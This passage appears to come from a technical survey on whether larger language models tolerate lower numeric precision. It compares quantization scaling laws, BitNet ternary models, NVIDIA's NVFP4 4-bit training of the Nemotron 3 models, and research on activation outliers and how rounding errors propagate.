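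Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training*, found that the best precision rises with the training budget. They trained 366 models, most of them with 41 to 679 million parameters, on 10 to 100 billion tokens, and varied the exponent bits E and mantissa bits M separately. Their law adds this gap to the standard loss:

gap = (D^0.516 / N^0.237) × log₂ G / (γ × (E + 0.5)^3.19 × (M + 0.5)^2.95)

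Here γ is again a fitted constant and G is the group size. Exponent bits matter slightly more than mantissa bits, and the best 4-bit and 8-bit layouts come out as E2M1 and E4M3, both of which current chips use.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the data, this gap grows by a factor of 1.9, so larger budgets need more bits. The fitted exponents imply that each tenfold increase in training compute raises the best precision by only about 6%, or a quarter of a bit at 4 bits. Sun and colleagues estimate that the optimum stays between 4 and 8 bits for budgets from 10²¹ to 10³¹ operations. In practice, this is nearly the same as recommending a constant precision, but the slight rise still contradicts the claim that larger models need less. Since the optimum rises with the amount of data, Sun and colleagues also suggest starting a run in 4 or 8 bits and raising the precision as training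 goes on.

The conflict with Chen and colleagues is harder to dismiss, because for the same change the gap shrinks by 28% under one law and nearly doubles under the other. The two groups rounded different values. Sun and colleagues rounded the weights in both passes and the copies of the activations used to compute weight gradients. They left the forward activations in 16 bits because rounding those to 3 bits did much more harm. Most of their runs also used one scale factor per channel, and some formats had only 3 bits.

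Their choice of formula may also contribute. They use the same exponents for the gap as for the 16-bit loss, after finding that separate fits gave similar values, whereas Chen and colleagues fitted the gap's exponents separately. Of the settings Chen and colleagues tried, weight-only rounding is the nearest match, and its data exponent was 0.16, less than a third of 0.516. Neither group ran an experiment that would isolate the cause, such as training the same models with and without rounding in the backward pass.

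The two laws also differ in their predictions for very long training runs. The floating-point law predicts that more data makes a model with 1 billion parameters worse beyond 27 trillion tokens in 8 bits and beyond 0.4 trillion in 4 bits. Under the law of Chen and colleagues, more data keeps helping a 4-bit model. Their runs stopped at 200 billion tokens, before the point where the floating-point law predicts that more data hurts.

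### One-bit and ternary weights

Several groups have gone below 4 bits by rounding the weights much more coarsely than the activations. In *BitNet*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) replaced every weight in the main matrices with +1 or −1 times a scale factor and kept activations in 8 bits. They normalised the activations before each rounding to keep the size of the outputs stable. Training updates a high-precision copy of the weights, but most updates leave the 1-bit weights unchanged. The best remedy they found was a larger learning rate, at which the 16-bit model failed to train.

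"BitNet: Scaling 1-bit Transformers for Large Language Models" compared 1-bit models of 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the widest range of sizes in this line of work, with 16-bit models trained on the same data. The loss of the 1-bit models followed a power law in the number of parameters. A curve fitted to models of up to 6.7 billion parameters accurately predicted the losses at 13 and 30 billion. The gap in loss between the 1-bit and 16-bit models shrank as the models grew.

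This is the clearest case of a gap shrinking with size in models trained with rounding, but two other explanations remain open. First, every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest had 240 times fewer tokens per parameter than the smallest. Second, the gap would shrink even if every 1-bit model effectively lost the same fraction of its parameters. With α at 0.30, a 240-fold increase in size would then cut the gap by about four fifths, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether it shrank faster than that. The result supports the first sense of the claim, a smaller gap at a fixed number of bits, and leaves the others undecided.

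Ternary weights, which can be −1, 0 or +1, hold log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits each. Panferov and colleagues cite BitNet and the Spectra family, which includes ternary models, as evidence that rounding only the weights during training works for small and medium-sized language models. In their own weight-only runs, on models with up to 200 million parameters, 2-bit weights gave the lowest loss for a given model size in bits. When they also rounded activations, the best precision was 4 bits.

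*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest training run in this line of work, in which a ternary model with 2 billion parameters was trained on 4 trillion tokens, again with 8-bit activations. The model averaged 54.2 over 16 benchmarks, against 55.2 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 48.7 for SmolLM2-1.7B and 42.1 for MiniCPM-2B, all in 16 bits. Its weights take up 0.4 GB, compared with 2.6 GB for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The comparison models come from other developers, and without a 16-bit version of the same model, the loss gap can't be measured. Results at a single size also can't show whether the gap changes as models grow.

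The model does give strong evidence on rounding during training. Ma and colleagues compared it with two larger models that their developers had converted to ternary weights after ordinary training. The natively trained model averaged 60.7 on 11 benchmarks, compared with 50.8 for the converted Falcon3-7B and 49.8 for the converted Llama-3-8B. Training with rounding more than made up for having a third to a quarter as many parameters. The model was also trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter, a level at which the post-training laws predict heavy damage from very coarse weights. That is far more data than the amount at which the floating-point law predicts harm even at 4 bits, though only a shorter run of the same model could show whether the later tokens still helped.

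Maskey and colleagues ask how to divide a fixed amount of memory between more parameters and more bits per weight. They trained models of 0.8, 1.4 and 3.9 billion parameters on 8 to 50 billion tokens, with weights in roughly 1 to 8 bits and activations in 16. Their preferred format spaces its values by k-means clustering, which places them where the weights are densest. It beat evenly spaced integers at every precision, most clearly below 4 bits. They fitted

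N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

with γ at 3.32, and concluded that the lowest stable precision makes the best use of memory.

That conclusion was built into the formula. The share per bit, (1 − e^(−P/γ))/P, falls as P rises for any positive γ, so the law would recommend the fewest bits whatever the measurements had been. The real test is a set of three models that each take up about 7.8 GB, all trained on the same 150 billion tokens:

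| Benchmark | 4 billion, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 50.2 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2 | 63.5 | 62.7 |

The 1-bit and 4-bit models both beat the 16-bit model on all 12 benchmarks in the full comparison, and the 1-bit model beat the 4-bit model on 9 of them, often narrowly. These results roughly match the law, which gives effective parameter counts of about 4 billion for the 16-bit model, 9 billion for the 4-bit model and 10 billion for the 1-bit model.

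The comparison favours coarse weights by giving them more training compute. Rounding only the weights saves no arithmetic in training, so the 1-bit model needed nearly eight times as much compute to train as the 16-bit one. It was trained on fewer than 5 tokens per parameter, against nearly 40 for the 16-bit model. It also runs more slowly, at 61 tokens per second for a single user, against 79 for the 4-bit model and 89 for the 16-bit one. All three models have the same memory budget, so to show that larger models need fewer bits, Maskey and colleagues would have to repeat the comparison at several budgets and find that the 1-bit model's lead grows with the budget.

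## Large training runs and released models in 8 and 4 bits

Controlled comparisons are rarer for larger models, because few developers will pay for a second training run just to measure the effect of rounding. Most of the public evidence on 4-bit training at scale comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips and publishes detailed reports on its own models. Training in 8 bits is already widespread, according to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, with DeepSeek-V3 among the examples. When NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model in 4 bits, it used an 8-bit model as the reference. Loss gaps in this section are percentages of the reference model's loss.

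### The NVFP4 format

Both 4-bit formats on NVIDIA's chips offer the same eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6, but they scale real numbers into that range differently. If the largest number in a group is 3.1, the ideal scale factor is 3.1/6, or about 0.52. MXFP4 allows only powers of two, and NVIDIA rounds up to 1 to avoid clipping. The 3.1 then becomes 3, and the group cannot use the values 4 and 6.

NVFP4 stores the scale factor as an 8-bit float with three mantissa bits, which can come close to 0.52. The largest number in each group is scaled to about 6, so the scale factor records it at almost 8-bit precision. Groups also have 16 numbers instead of 32. The scale factors have a narrower range, but an additional 32-bit factor for the whole matrix makes up for that.

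NVIDIA compared NVFP4 and MXFP4 by training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. The final loss was about 1.5% higher with NVFP4 than with 16-bit training, and about 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model.

### Why gradients need unbiased rounding

Training a layer takes three matrix multiplications at each step. The forward pass multiplies activations by weights. The backward pass multiplies the incoming gradient by the weights to get the gradient for the layer below, and by the activations to get the gradient for the weights. NVFP4 training rounds the inputs of all three multiplications.

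Most gradients are small. If a gradient equals 0.1 after scaling and lies between the available values 0 and 0.5, rounding to the nearest value gives 0 every time, so the weight never moves. Such one-sided errors don't cancel over many training steps. Stochastic rounding instead picks 0.5 with 20% probability and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.1.

Stochastic rounding makes a larger error at each step. In this example the typical error doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. Training can average out these errors in the gradients, but a prediction uses each rounded weight and activation directly. In NVIDIA's tests on a 1.2-billion-parameter Transformer, training converged with stochastic rounding of the gradients but diverged when the weights or the activations were rounded that way.

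NVIDIA's recipe has three other parts:

- Random Hadamard transforms spread out outliers in the inputs to the weight-update multiplication.
- Weights share scale factors in square blocks of 16 by 16, so that the forward and backward passes, which read the matrix in different directions, use the same rounded weights.
- About 15% of the layers, most of them at the end of the network, stay in 16 bits.

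Embeddings and the multiplication of queries by keys also stay in higher precision, so "training in 4 bits" means doing most of the multiplications in 4 bits.

### A 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens

NVIDIA tested the recipe on a hybrid model with 28 feed-forward blocks, 6 attention blocks and 28 Mamba blocks. A Mamba block carries forward a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens, while attention compares each token with all earlier ones. The gap between the 4-bit model's loss and the 8-bit reference stayed within 1% while the learning rate was constant, then widened to slightly more than 1.5% as the rate fell. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues saw the same timing when they rounded finished models.

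| Average score | Trained in 8 bits | Trained in 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |
| Programming | 59.52 | 56.67 |

The 4-bit model did worse on both programming tests, falling from 59.93 to 57.43 on HumanEval+ and from 59.11 to 55.91 on MBPP+. NVIDIA suspects noise, since the MBPP+ score dropped only at the last checkpoint. In a later experiment, reported in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) trained two smaller models three times each with the same 4-bit recipe. Programming scores differed between the best and worst runs by 5.6% for one model and 6.8% for the other. Both gaps are larger than the average drop of 4.8% here, so noise is a plausible explanation. The 3% multilingual gain may also be noise.

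NVIDIA ran all these tests in 16 bits, so they measure how good the weights are after 4-bit training, not how well the model would run in 4 bits.

Most of the loss gap came from rounding in the forward pass. When NVIDIA switched only that pass to 16 bits for the last 18% of training, which affected about 6% of the total computation, the gap shrank from 1.5% to 0.5%. Switching both passes eliminated the gap.

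The 12-billion-parameter model was also more sensitive to the design of the Hadamard transform than a 1.2-billion-parameter one. In the smaller model, the transform's size and randomness made practically no difference. In the larger one, a 4 by 4 transform gave a higher loss than a 16 by 16 one, and leaving out the random signs also made results worse. NVIDIA partly attributes this to larger models having more outliers, which counts against the idea that larger models tolerate low precision better. But the larger model's tests also ran to 4 trillion tokens, compared with 1 trillion for the smaller, so the longer training could be responsible.

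### Recipes compared at up to 1 trillion tokens

Agrusa and colleagues compared variants of the recipe on an 8-billion-parameter hybrid model and on Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feed-forward layer in a mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Nano has about 32 billion parameters, of which only 3.2 billion are active for any one token.

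The best recipe makes two main changes to NVIDIA's original. It replaces stochastic rounding of gradients with MS-EDEN, which randomly rotates the numbers and then rescales each group to remove the bias, with less error per step. For most other numbers it uses Four Over Six, which maps the largest number in each group to 6 or 4, whichever gives the smaller error. Together with finer scaling of the weights and more Hadamard transforms, these changes cut Nano's final loss gap by 0.36 percentage points, to under 0.81%, and the 8-billion-parameter model's gap by 0.24 points, to under 1.2%. Repeated runs differed by at most 0.06% in training loss, so the gains in loss are larger than this variation, but most of the differences in benchmark scores were within the noise.

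Even this recipe failed when every layer was in 4 bits. The 8-billion-parameter model trained normally at first but diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. A close variant with no layers in 16 bits had worked on small models in short runs. With the last 15% of layers in 16 bits, both models reached 1 trillion tokens without trouble. Agrusa and colleagues suspect that 4 bits cannot represent something the final layers need, in which case better rounding methods would not help.

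The ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and some that ended up weaker looked better than the strongest at the start. Most of the controlled experiments behind the scaling laws for 4-bit training stopped at 100 billion tokens. Those experiments used much smaller models, which may settle sooner, but a comparison of that length could still rank two methods in the wrong order.

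Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, tested 4-bit training on a standard Transformer, an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 type trained on 160 billion tokens. With the last four blocks in 16 bits, a recipe built on NVIDIA's software reached a final loss 0.87% higher than 16-bit training. A faster MXFP4 recipe ended 2.11% higher. The two recipes ran at 1.4 and 2 times the speed of 16-bit training, well below the sixfold speed-up that NVIDIA lists for 4-bit arithmetic on its GB300 chip. Computing scale factors and rearranging data account for much of the difference.

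### Nemotron 3 Super and Ultra

The largest documented 4-bit training runs are two models in NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, both mixture-of-experts hybrids of Mamba and attention. Super has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens. Ultra has 550 billion, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion. Both use the NVFP4 recipe with the last 15% of the network in 16 bits. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), attention projections, embeddings and the layers that compress data on its way to the experts are also in 16 bits, and the Mamba output projections are in 8 because too many of their values became zero in 4 bits.

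Zeros also built up in Super's gradients, and by the end of training 7% of its parameters had a weight gradient of exactly zero. NVIDIA traced the cause on the smaller Nano, where 4-bit training produced about three times as many zeros as 16-bit training after 1 trillion tokens. The 16-bit version reached a similar count only after 10 trillion. Many of the 16-bit version's gradients were already below 10⁻¹², and 4-bit rounding turned such values into zeros. The damage seems to have been mild. When NVIDIA switched a copy of Super to 8 bits for 1.6 trillion tokens near the end of training, the loss improved but benchmark scores did not.

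No full 16-bit run of Ultra exists for comparison, so NVIDIA took checkpoints from the 4-bit run at 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched each to 16 bits and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports an average gap of less than 0.4% between these branches and the 4-bit run, which is smaller than the gaps NVIDIA had measured on smaller models.

This method may underestimate the gap. The branches started from weights that had trained in 4 bits, and the gaps for the two earlier branches were still widening when they ended, from 0.27% and 0.28% at the start to 0.33% and 0.34%. The third branch ended with a gap of 0.03%, but both versions were diverging by then, so that figure is weak evidence about tolerance for low precision.

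Ultra's training broke down twice. The first breakdown, at about 8 trillion tokens, was caused by too little precision in a part of training that was not in 4 bits. To save time, NVIDIA had begun adding up the output layer's gradients in 16 bits (BF16) instead of 32. Two auxiliary blocks, which learn to predict tokens further ahead, contributed to the same sum with a weight of 0.05 each. BF16 has 7 mantissa bits, so adding a number smaller than about 1/256 of the running total leaves the total unchanged, and almost all of the auxiliary blocks' contribution was lost. Training recovered after NVIDIA went back to an earlier checkpoint and to 32-bit sums.

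The second breakdown came at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause. Switching everything to 16 bits did not stop it, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause, though earlier 4-bit training could have contributed. Lowering the learning rate early, from the 15-trillion-token checkpoint, helped, and NVIDIA cut the run short at 20 trillion tokens.

### Does the gap shrink with size?

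NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison of model sizes in large 4-bit runs. The gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training was under 1% for Nano, which has 3 billion active parameters, and under 0.6% for a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion. NVIDIA concludes that the gap shrinks as models grow, in agreement with Chen and colleagues.

The step from 3 to 8 billion active parameters narrowed the gap by about 0.4 points, roughly as much as a better recipe did when Agrusa and colleagues cut Nano's gap by 0.36 points without changing its size. Earlier work by Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), *Towards Efficient Pre-training*, had suggested the opposite trend. They reported that rounding noise grew with model size and data, and chose more cautious settings for that reason. But their results show hardly any trend. With 4-bit arithmetic in the forward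 pass of the feed-forward blocks and 8 bits elsewhere, the gap was 1.7% for a 125-million-parameter Llama model and 1.6% for a 1-billion-parameter one.

Put side by side, NVIDIA's larger runs seem to favour size:

| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Loss gap | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense hybrid | 8 billion (all) | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | 16-bit run |
| Dense hybrid | 12 billion (all) | 10 trillion | just over 1.5% | 8-bit run |
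| Nemotron 3 Nano, newer recipe | 32 billion (3 billion) | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | 16-bit run |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 billion) | 20 trillion | under 0.4% | 16-bit branches |

The models in this table also differ in how much they were trained. The 12-billion-parameter model, which has the largest gap, trained on about 830 tokens per parameter, compared with 125 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Nano and Ultra make the fairest comparison, with 32 and 36 tokens per parameter. Ultra is 17 times larger than Nano, and its gap is about half as big as Nano's.

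Even if the branch method gives the right figure for Ultra, the halved gap is only weak evidence that the larger model tolerates rounding better. Under the standard scaling law with α at 0.30, a model 17 times larger would have a gap about 2.4 times smaller even if rounding wasted the same share of its parameters. That would put Ultra at about 0.34%, close to what NVIDIA measured. This calculation is rough because nobody fitted that α to mixture-of-experts models, but the measured gaps fit a constant tolerance at least as well as a rising one.

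Ultra's training run shows that 4-bit training can work with 550 billion parameters, given enough exceptions, but it can't show that a smaller model would have needed more bits. The smaller models in the table were also trained in 4 bits.

### Models released in 4 bits

Released models are often quantised a second time, in a separate step after training. NVIDIA pretrained Super and Ultra in 4 bits, continued with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and then rounded the finished models to NVFP4. The two rounds are not entirely independent, since NVIDIA (2026) describes the pretraining recipe as quantisation-aware on Ultra's model card.

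Both releases mix precisions. Super averages 4.75 bits per number and Ultra 5.03. In Ultra, only the experts that handle selected tokens are in 4 bits. The experts that every token passes through and the Mamba layers are in 8, and the attention layers are in 16. The six tests below appear in the results for both models:

| Benchmark | Super, 16 bits | Super, 4.75 bits | Ultra, 16 bits | Ultra, 5.03 bits |
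|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 79.2 | 79.4 | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 | 43.5 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 18.3 | 17.4 | 26.7 | 26.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 72.6 | 73.3 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 58.3 | 58.1 | 65.4 | 65.5 |
| RULER (retrieval from 1 million tokens) | 91.6 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 94.0 |

On average, Super lost about 0.2 points and Ultra about 0.1, so a model more than four times larger was barely more robust. Any benefit of size may have run out by this point, as the gains within the Qwen3 family also levelled off at 4 bits. Ultra lost more on tasks that take many steps, falling from 56.4 to 53.9 on Terminal Bench and from 44.4 to 41.4 on a web-browsing test. NVIDIA ran the two versions of Ultra on different releases of the serving software, which may explain part of these larger drops.

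The larger model's higher average precision doesn't mean that it needed more bits. For Super, NVIDIA fixed the average at 4.75 bits and used software to choose which layers to keep at higher precision. For Ultra, it tried averages from 4.85 to 7.19 bits. Most test scores were flat across that range. Only the long-document score changed clearly, rising from 62.3 at 4.85 bits to 64.7 at 5.03 and then levelling off.

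Which layers get the extra bits can matter a great deal. An intermediate version of Ultra kept a median of 84.7% of its 16-bit scores with Four Over Six scaling when its Mamba layers were also in 4 bits. Keeping those layers in 8 bits raised this to 98.5% and added only 0.18 bits per number on average. A simpler scaling rule kept 98.3% even with the Mamba layers in 4 bits, so the loss came from combining Four Over Six with 4-bit Mamba layers.

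Other developers' large models also run in 4 bits. NVIDIA ran speed tests on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations, and on Moonshot's 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 in NVFP4. These tests did not measure accuracy loss or include smaller versions of the same models.

The choice of format for a release depends heavily on hardware. Ultra takes about 1.1 TB in 16 bits, 540 GiB in 8 bits and 330 GiB in its NVFP4 version. On a server with eight of NVIDIA's older H100 chips, the 8-bit version leaves roughly 10 GiB per chip for everything besides the weights, and the NVFP4 version leaves about 40 GiB. Those chips have no 4-bit arithmetic, so they multiply the 4-bit weights in 16 bits. This is still at least as fast as running the model in 8 bits, because the extra memory allows larger batches.

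NVIDIA also released much smaller models in NVFP4, the 4-bit format it used at 550 billion parameters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) presents these models, which have 120 and 30 billion parameters. NVIDIA's chips offer no faster format below 4 bits, so we cannot tell from these releases whether a larger model could tolerate 3 bits.

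## Measurements inside models: how rounding errors arise and spread

Loss gaps and benchmark scores measure only how rounding affects a model's output. Several groups have also compared the values inside models with and without rounding. They found that some effects help larger models and others hurt them, and that the net effect depends largely on which numbers are rounded.

### Outlier features and 8-bit arithmetic

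The best-known effect that hurts larger models comes from outlier features. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, tested models that multiply 8-bit weights by 8-bit activations. They measured perplexity on web text for five models of one family:

| Parameters | 32 bits | 8 bits, one scale factor per matrix | 8 bits, one scale factor per vector | LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
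| 125 million | 25.65 | 87.76 | 35.84 | 25.83 |
| 1.3 billion | 15.91 | 16.55 | 16.82 | 15.93 |
| 2.7 billion | 14.43 | 15.11 | 14.98 | 14.44 |
| 6.7 billion | 13.30 | 14.59 | 14.13 | 13.24 |
| 13 billion | 12.45 | 19.08 | 16.48 | 12.45 |

With one scale factor per matrix, the loss gap falls from 1.23 at 125 million parameters to 0.04 at 1.3 billion, then rises to 0.43 at 13 billion. The 13-billion-parameter model in 8 bits did worse than the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

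Dettmers and colleagues counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and for at least 6% of the tokens. Other dimensions usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5. Outliers affected about 65% of layers in the 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, and every layer at 6.7 billion parameters, where they appeared for about 75% of tokens. GPT-J came from a different developer, so size may not explain the whole jump. The spread is gradual when plotted against perplexity instead of size, and the number of outlier dimensions rises steadily as perplexity falls. Size may therefore matter partly because larger models are better trained.

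Eight bits stopped being enough because of outliers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the most common outlier has a typical value of −58. A scale factor that fits it makes each step 58/127, or about 0.46, so the ordinary values between −3.5 and 3.5 share only 17 levels, which is about 4 bits of precision. Giving each token's vector its own scale factor hardly helps, because most tokens have outliers in the same dimensions.

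The typical outlier grew from 40 at 6.7 billion parameters to 58 at 13 billion, which reduces the precision of the other dimensions by about half a bit. Models of these sizes are about 4,100 and 5,100 numbers wide, so averaging over the extra width could offset at most a sixth of a bit of that loss.

LLM.int8() multiplies the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and everything else in 8, then adds the results. Models of up to 13 billion parameters had at most seven such dimensions, about 0.1% of all values. The method restored these models' full accuracy and also preserved the accuracy of OPT models up to 175 billion parameters. When Dettmers and colleagues set the outliers to zero instead, perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% when they zeroed seven random dimensions.

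### Which parts of a model need more bits

A model that keeps seven dimensions in 16 bits and thousands of others in 8 bits has no single required precision. Required precision also differs between matrices. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) distinguishes systematic outliers, which affect many tokens, from massive outliers, which affect only a few. Systematic outliers appear mainly in the attention projections and the first matrices of the feed-forward block. Massive outliers appear almost exclusively at the block's last matrix, with values above 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers. Most of the activation error in the 4-bit training experiments also came from the input to that matrix.

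According to *SmoothRot* (2025), rescaling each dimension handles systematic outliers by moving the quantization difficulty into the weights, but works poorly on massive outliers. Rotation handles massive outliers better, but at 4 bits it can increase the total error if those outliers are extremely large.

### Where outliers come from

Massive outliers appear abruptly. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they emerge in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and stay almost constant until layer 30. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that one or two early feed-forward blocks produce the extreme values for a few tokens. Residual connections carry these values through the middle layers, and late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

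These feed-forward blocks multiply two transformed copies of their input, so their output grows with the square of the input's strength in a particular direction. A token whose input points in that direction activates all the affected dimensions at once.

Outliers are closely linked to attention sinks, tokens that attract attention whatever their meaning. Attention proportions must add up to 1, so a part of the attention block with nothing to contribute still has to attend to something. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a remedy, a learned gate that can shut off the attention output directly. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), input-dependent gates reduced both sinks and massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues could suppress either one without harming language modelling, so neither seems essential.

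Other causes are still in dispute. *S2D* (2026) attributes outliers to uncontrolled growth in the spectral norm of weight matrices, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Penalising this growth during fine-tuning reduced outliers and improved results with 4-bit weights and activations. This penalty can be used alongside gates, since early blocks may produce extreme values because their weights have grown large.

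### Do larger models have larger outliers?

Within a family they often do. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that the largest activations grow with model size in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. A wider survey shows that the pattern breaks easily. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 versions of recent open models. These are the largest activations at a representative layer, with model sizes in parameters:

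| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7,968 (1.5B) | 13,248 (7B) | 22,144 (32B) |
| Qwen3 | 14,208 (1.7B) | 17,664 (8B) | 35,328 (32B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 122 (0.8B) | 956 (9B) | 167 (27B) |
| Gemma 2 | 2,992 (2B) | 1,656 (9B) | 157,696 (27B) |

Outliers grow with size in Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 has a peak about 200 times lower than the similar-sized Qwen3. Architecture also matters, since a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 with 30 billion parameters peaks at 1,512, about 23 times lower than the ordinary 32-billion-parameter model. If a developer uses this architecture only in its largest models, the effect of the architecture could be mistaken for a benefit of size.

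The peak also grew during training in one model, Ling-mini, from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. This may be one reason why more training data makes rounded models worse, though the laws that describe that effect mostly concern rounded weights, not activations.

In a simple 8-bit test, Chen, Tian and colleagues found that models with higher peaks had larger rounding errors. But the raw peaks overstate the problem because, as *SmoothRot* points out, normalisation shrinks the largest values before they reach the query, key and value matrices.

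### How errors in the weights arise and spread

When only the weights are rounded, larger models have the advantage. Zhou and colleagues looked for the reason inside the five Qwen3 models that kept more of their benchmark scores as they grew. Suppose one output of a layer is the dot product w·x, and rounding changes the weights by e. The error in the output is then e·x. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the average squares of the two, and in decibels it splits into three terms:

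signal-to-noise ratio = M + S − A

- M is the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors. One more bit adds about 6 decibels.
- S is the strength of the activations in the direction of the weights w.
- A is the strength of the activations in the direction of the error e.

A rounding error does little harm if the activations rarely point in the same direction as the error. Lowering the precision mainly reduces M, whereas the rounding method changes both M and A. The task affects S and A. School mathematics problems gave the lowest ratio of the three tasks, mostly because the activations aligned more with the errors.

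If the averaging argument is right, A should fall faster than S in wider models. But when Zhou and colleagues rounded the Qwen3 models to 3 bits, M also changed, rising from the smallest models to the middle sizes and then falling slightly, while S and A both tended to fall. Together these changes gave larger models a higher ratio, though not at every step, and no single term explained the gain.

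They then followed the errors from layer to layer. If R is the error energy relative to the signal, it changes roughly as

R after the layer = G × R before the layer + Q

where Q is the new error from rounding that layer's weights and G is how much the layer amplifies the error it receives. Small differences in G add up. With Q at 0.01 and 30 layers, R ends at about 0.3 if G is 1, at 1.6 if G is 1.1 and at 0.16 if G is 0.95.

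In the real models, inherited error made up most of the total at every depth. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, kept amplifying it through the middle layers. The larger models mostly passed it on unchanged or slightly reduced, and most of their layers also added less new error.

The evidence that larger models amplify errors less is weaker than the evidence that they introduce smaller new ones. Zhou and colleagues computed G from error energy summed over all dimensions, so a few high-energy dimensions can dominate it. A similar sum over the whole model correctly predicted which of two model sizes would keep more of its score in only 47.7% of cases, no better than chance. The error in a typical dimension predicted this correctly in about 88% of cases, and by that measure larger models still had less accumulated error in most layers. All of these results are for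 rounded weights with precise activations, in one model family.

### Repair after damage to retrieval heads

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, studied how well the rest of a model compensates when one part is damaged. In their task, the prompt mentions Mary and John, then describes John giving a drink to someone, and the model should answer "Mary". An attention block has several heads that work in parallel. Retrieval heads find the right name and raise its logit, the score that determines its probability. Copy-suppression heads lower that logit, apparently to correct overconfidence.

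The measure of success is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Gupta and colleagues switched off retrieval heads and compared the contribution they removed, which they call the deficit, with the actual drop at the output:

drop at the output = deficit − repair

Repair comes mainly from copy-suppression heads that suppress less when there is less to suppress, and from other components that contribute more. The final normalisation also makes a small correction.

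The comparison used six Pythia models trained on the same text in the same order. Switching off the same number of heads would damage each model differently, so the results were interpolated to a deficit of 0.5 logits in every model. Pythia-410M recovered the whole deficit and ended 0.05 logits above its original margin, while Pythia-12B remained about 0.38 logits below its own. Copy suppression normally lowered the answer by 1.1 logits in the small model and only 0.2 in the large one, so the small model had much more suppression to release.

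A second test used 2,000 new prompts and deficits of about 0.8 logits. It also blocked both kinds of repair, by holding the heads responsible for them at their normal outputs:

| Pythia model | Deficit | Drop at the output | Drop with repair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
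| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative drop means the margin improved. The three smaller models repaired everything, while the three larger ones repaired between a third and a half. Blocking repair also hurt the larger models, so they still compensate partly. The difference could also be due to the larger models' lighter training rather than their size.

Switching heads off is much harsher than rounding them, so Gupta and colleagues also rounded the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits. In one test, run only on Pythia-410M, they deliberately chose a bad scale factor by stretching the range threefold on the side of the largest weight. This roughly doubles the rounding step if the extremes on both sides are similar. With ten heads rounded this way, the deficit was 1.70 logits but the output fell by only 0.54. This shows that repair also works when heads are damaged but still active. The test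 is weak evidence about ordinary 4-bit rounding, which does less damage.

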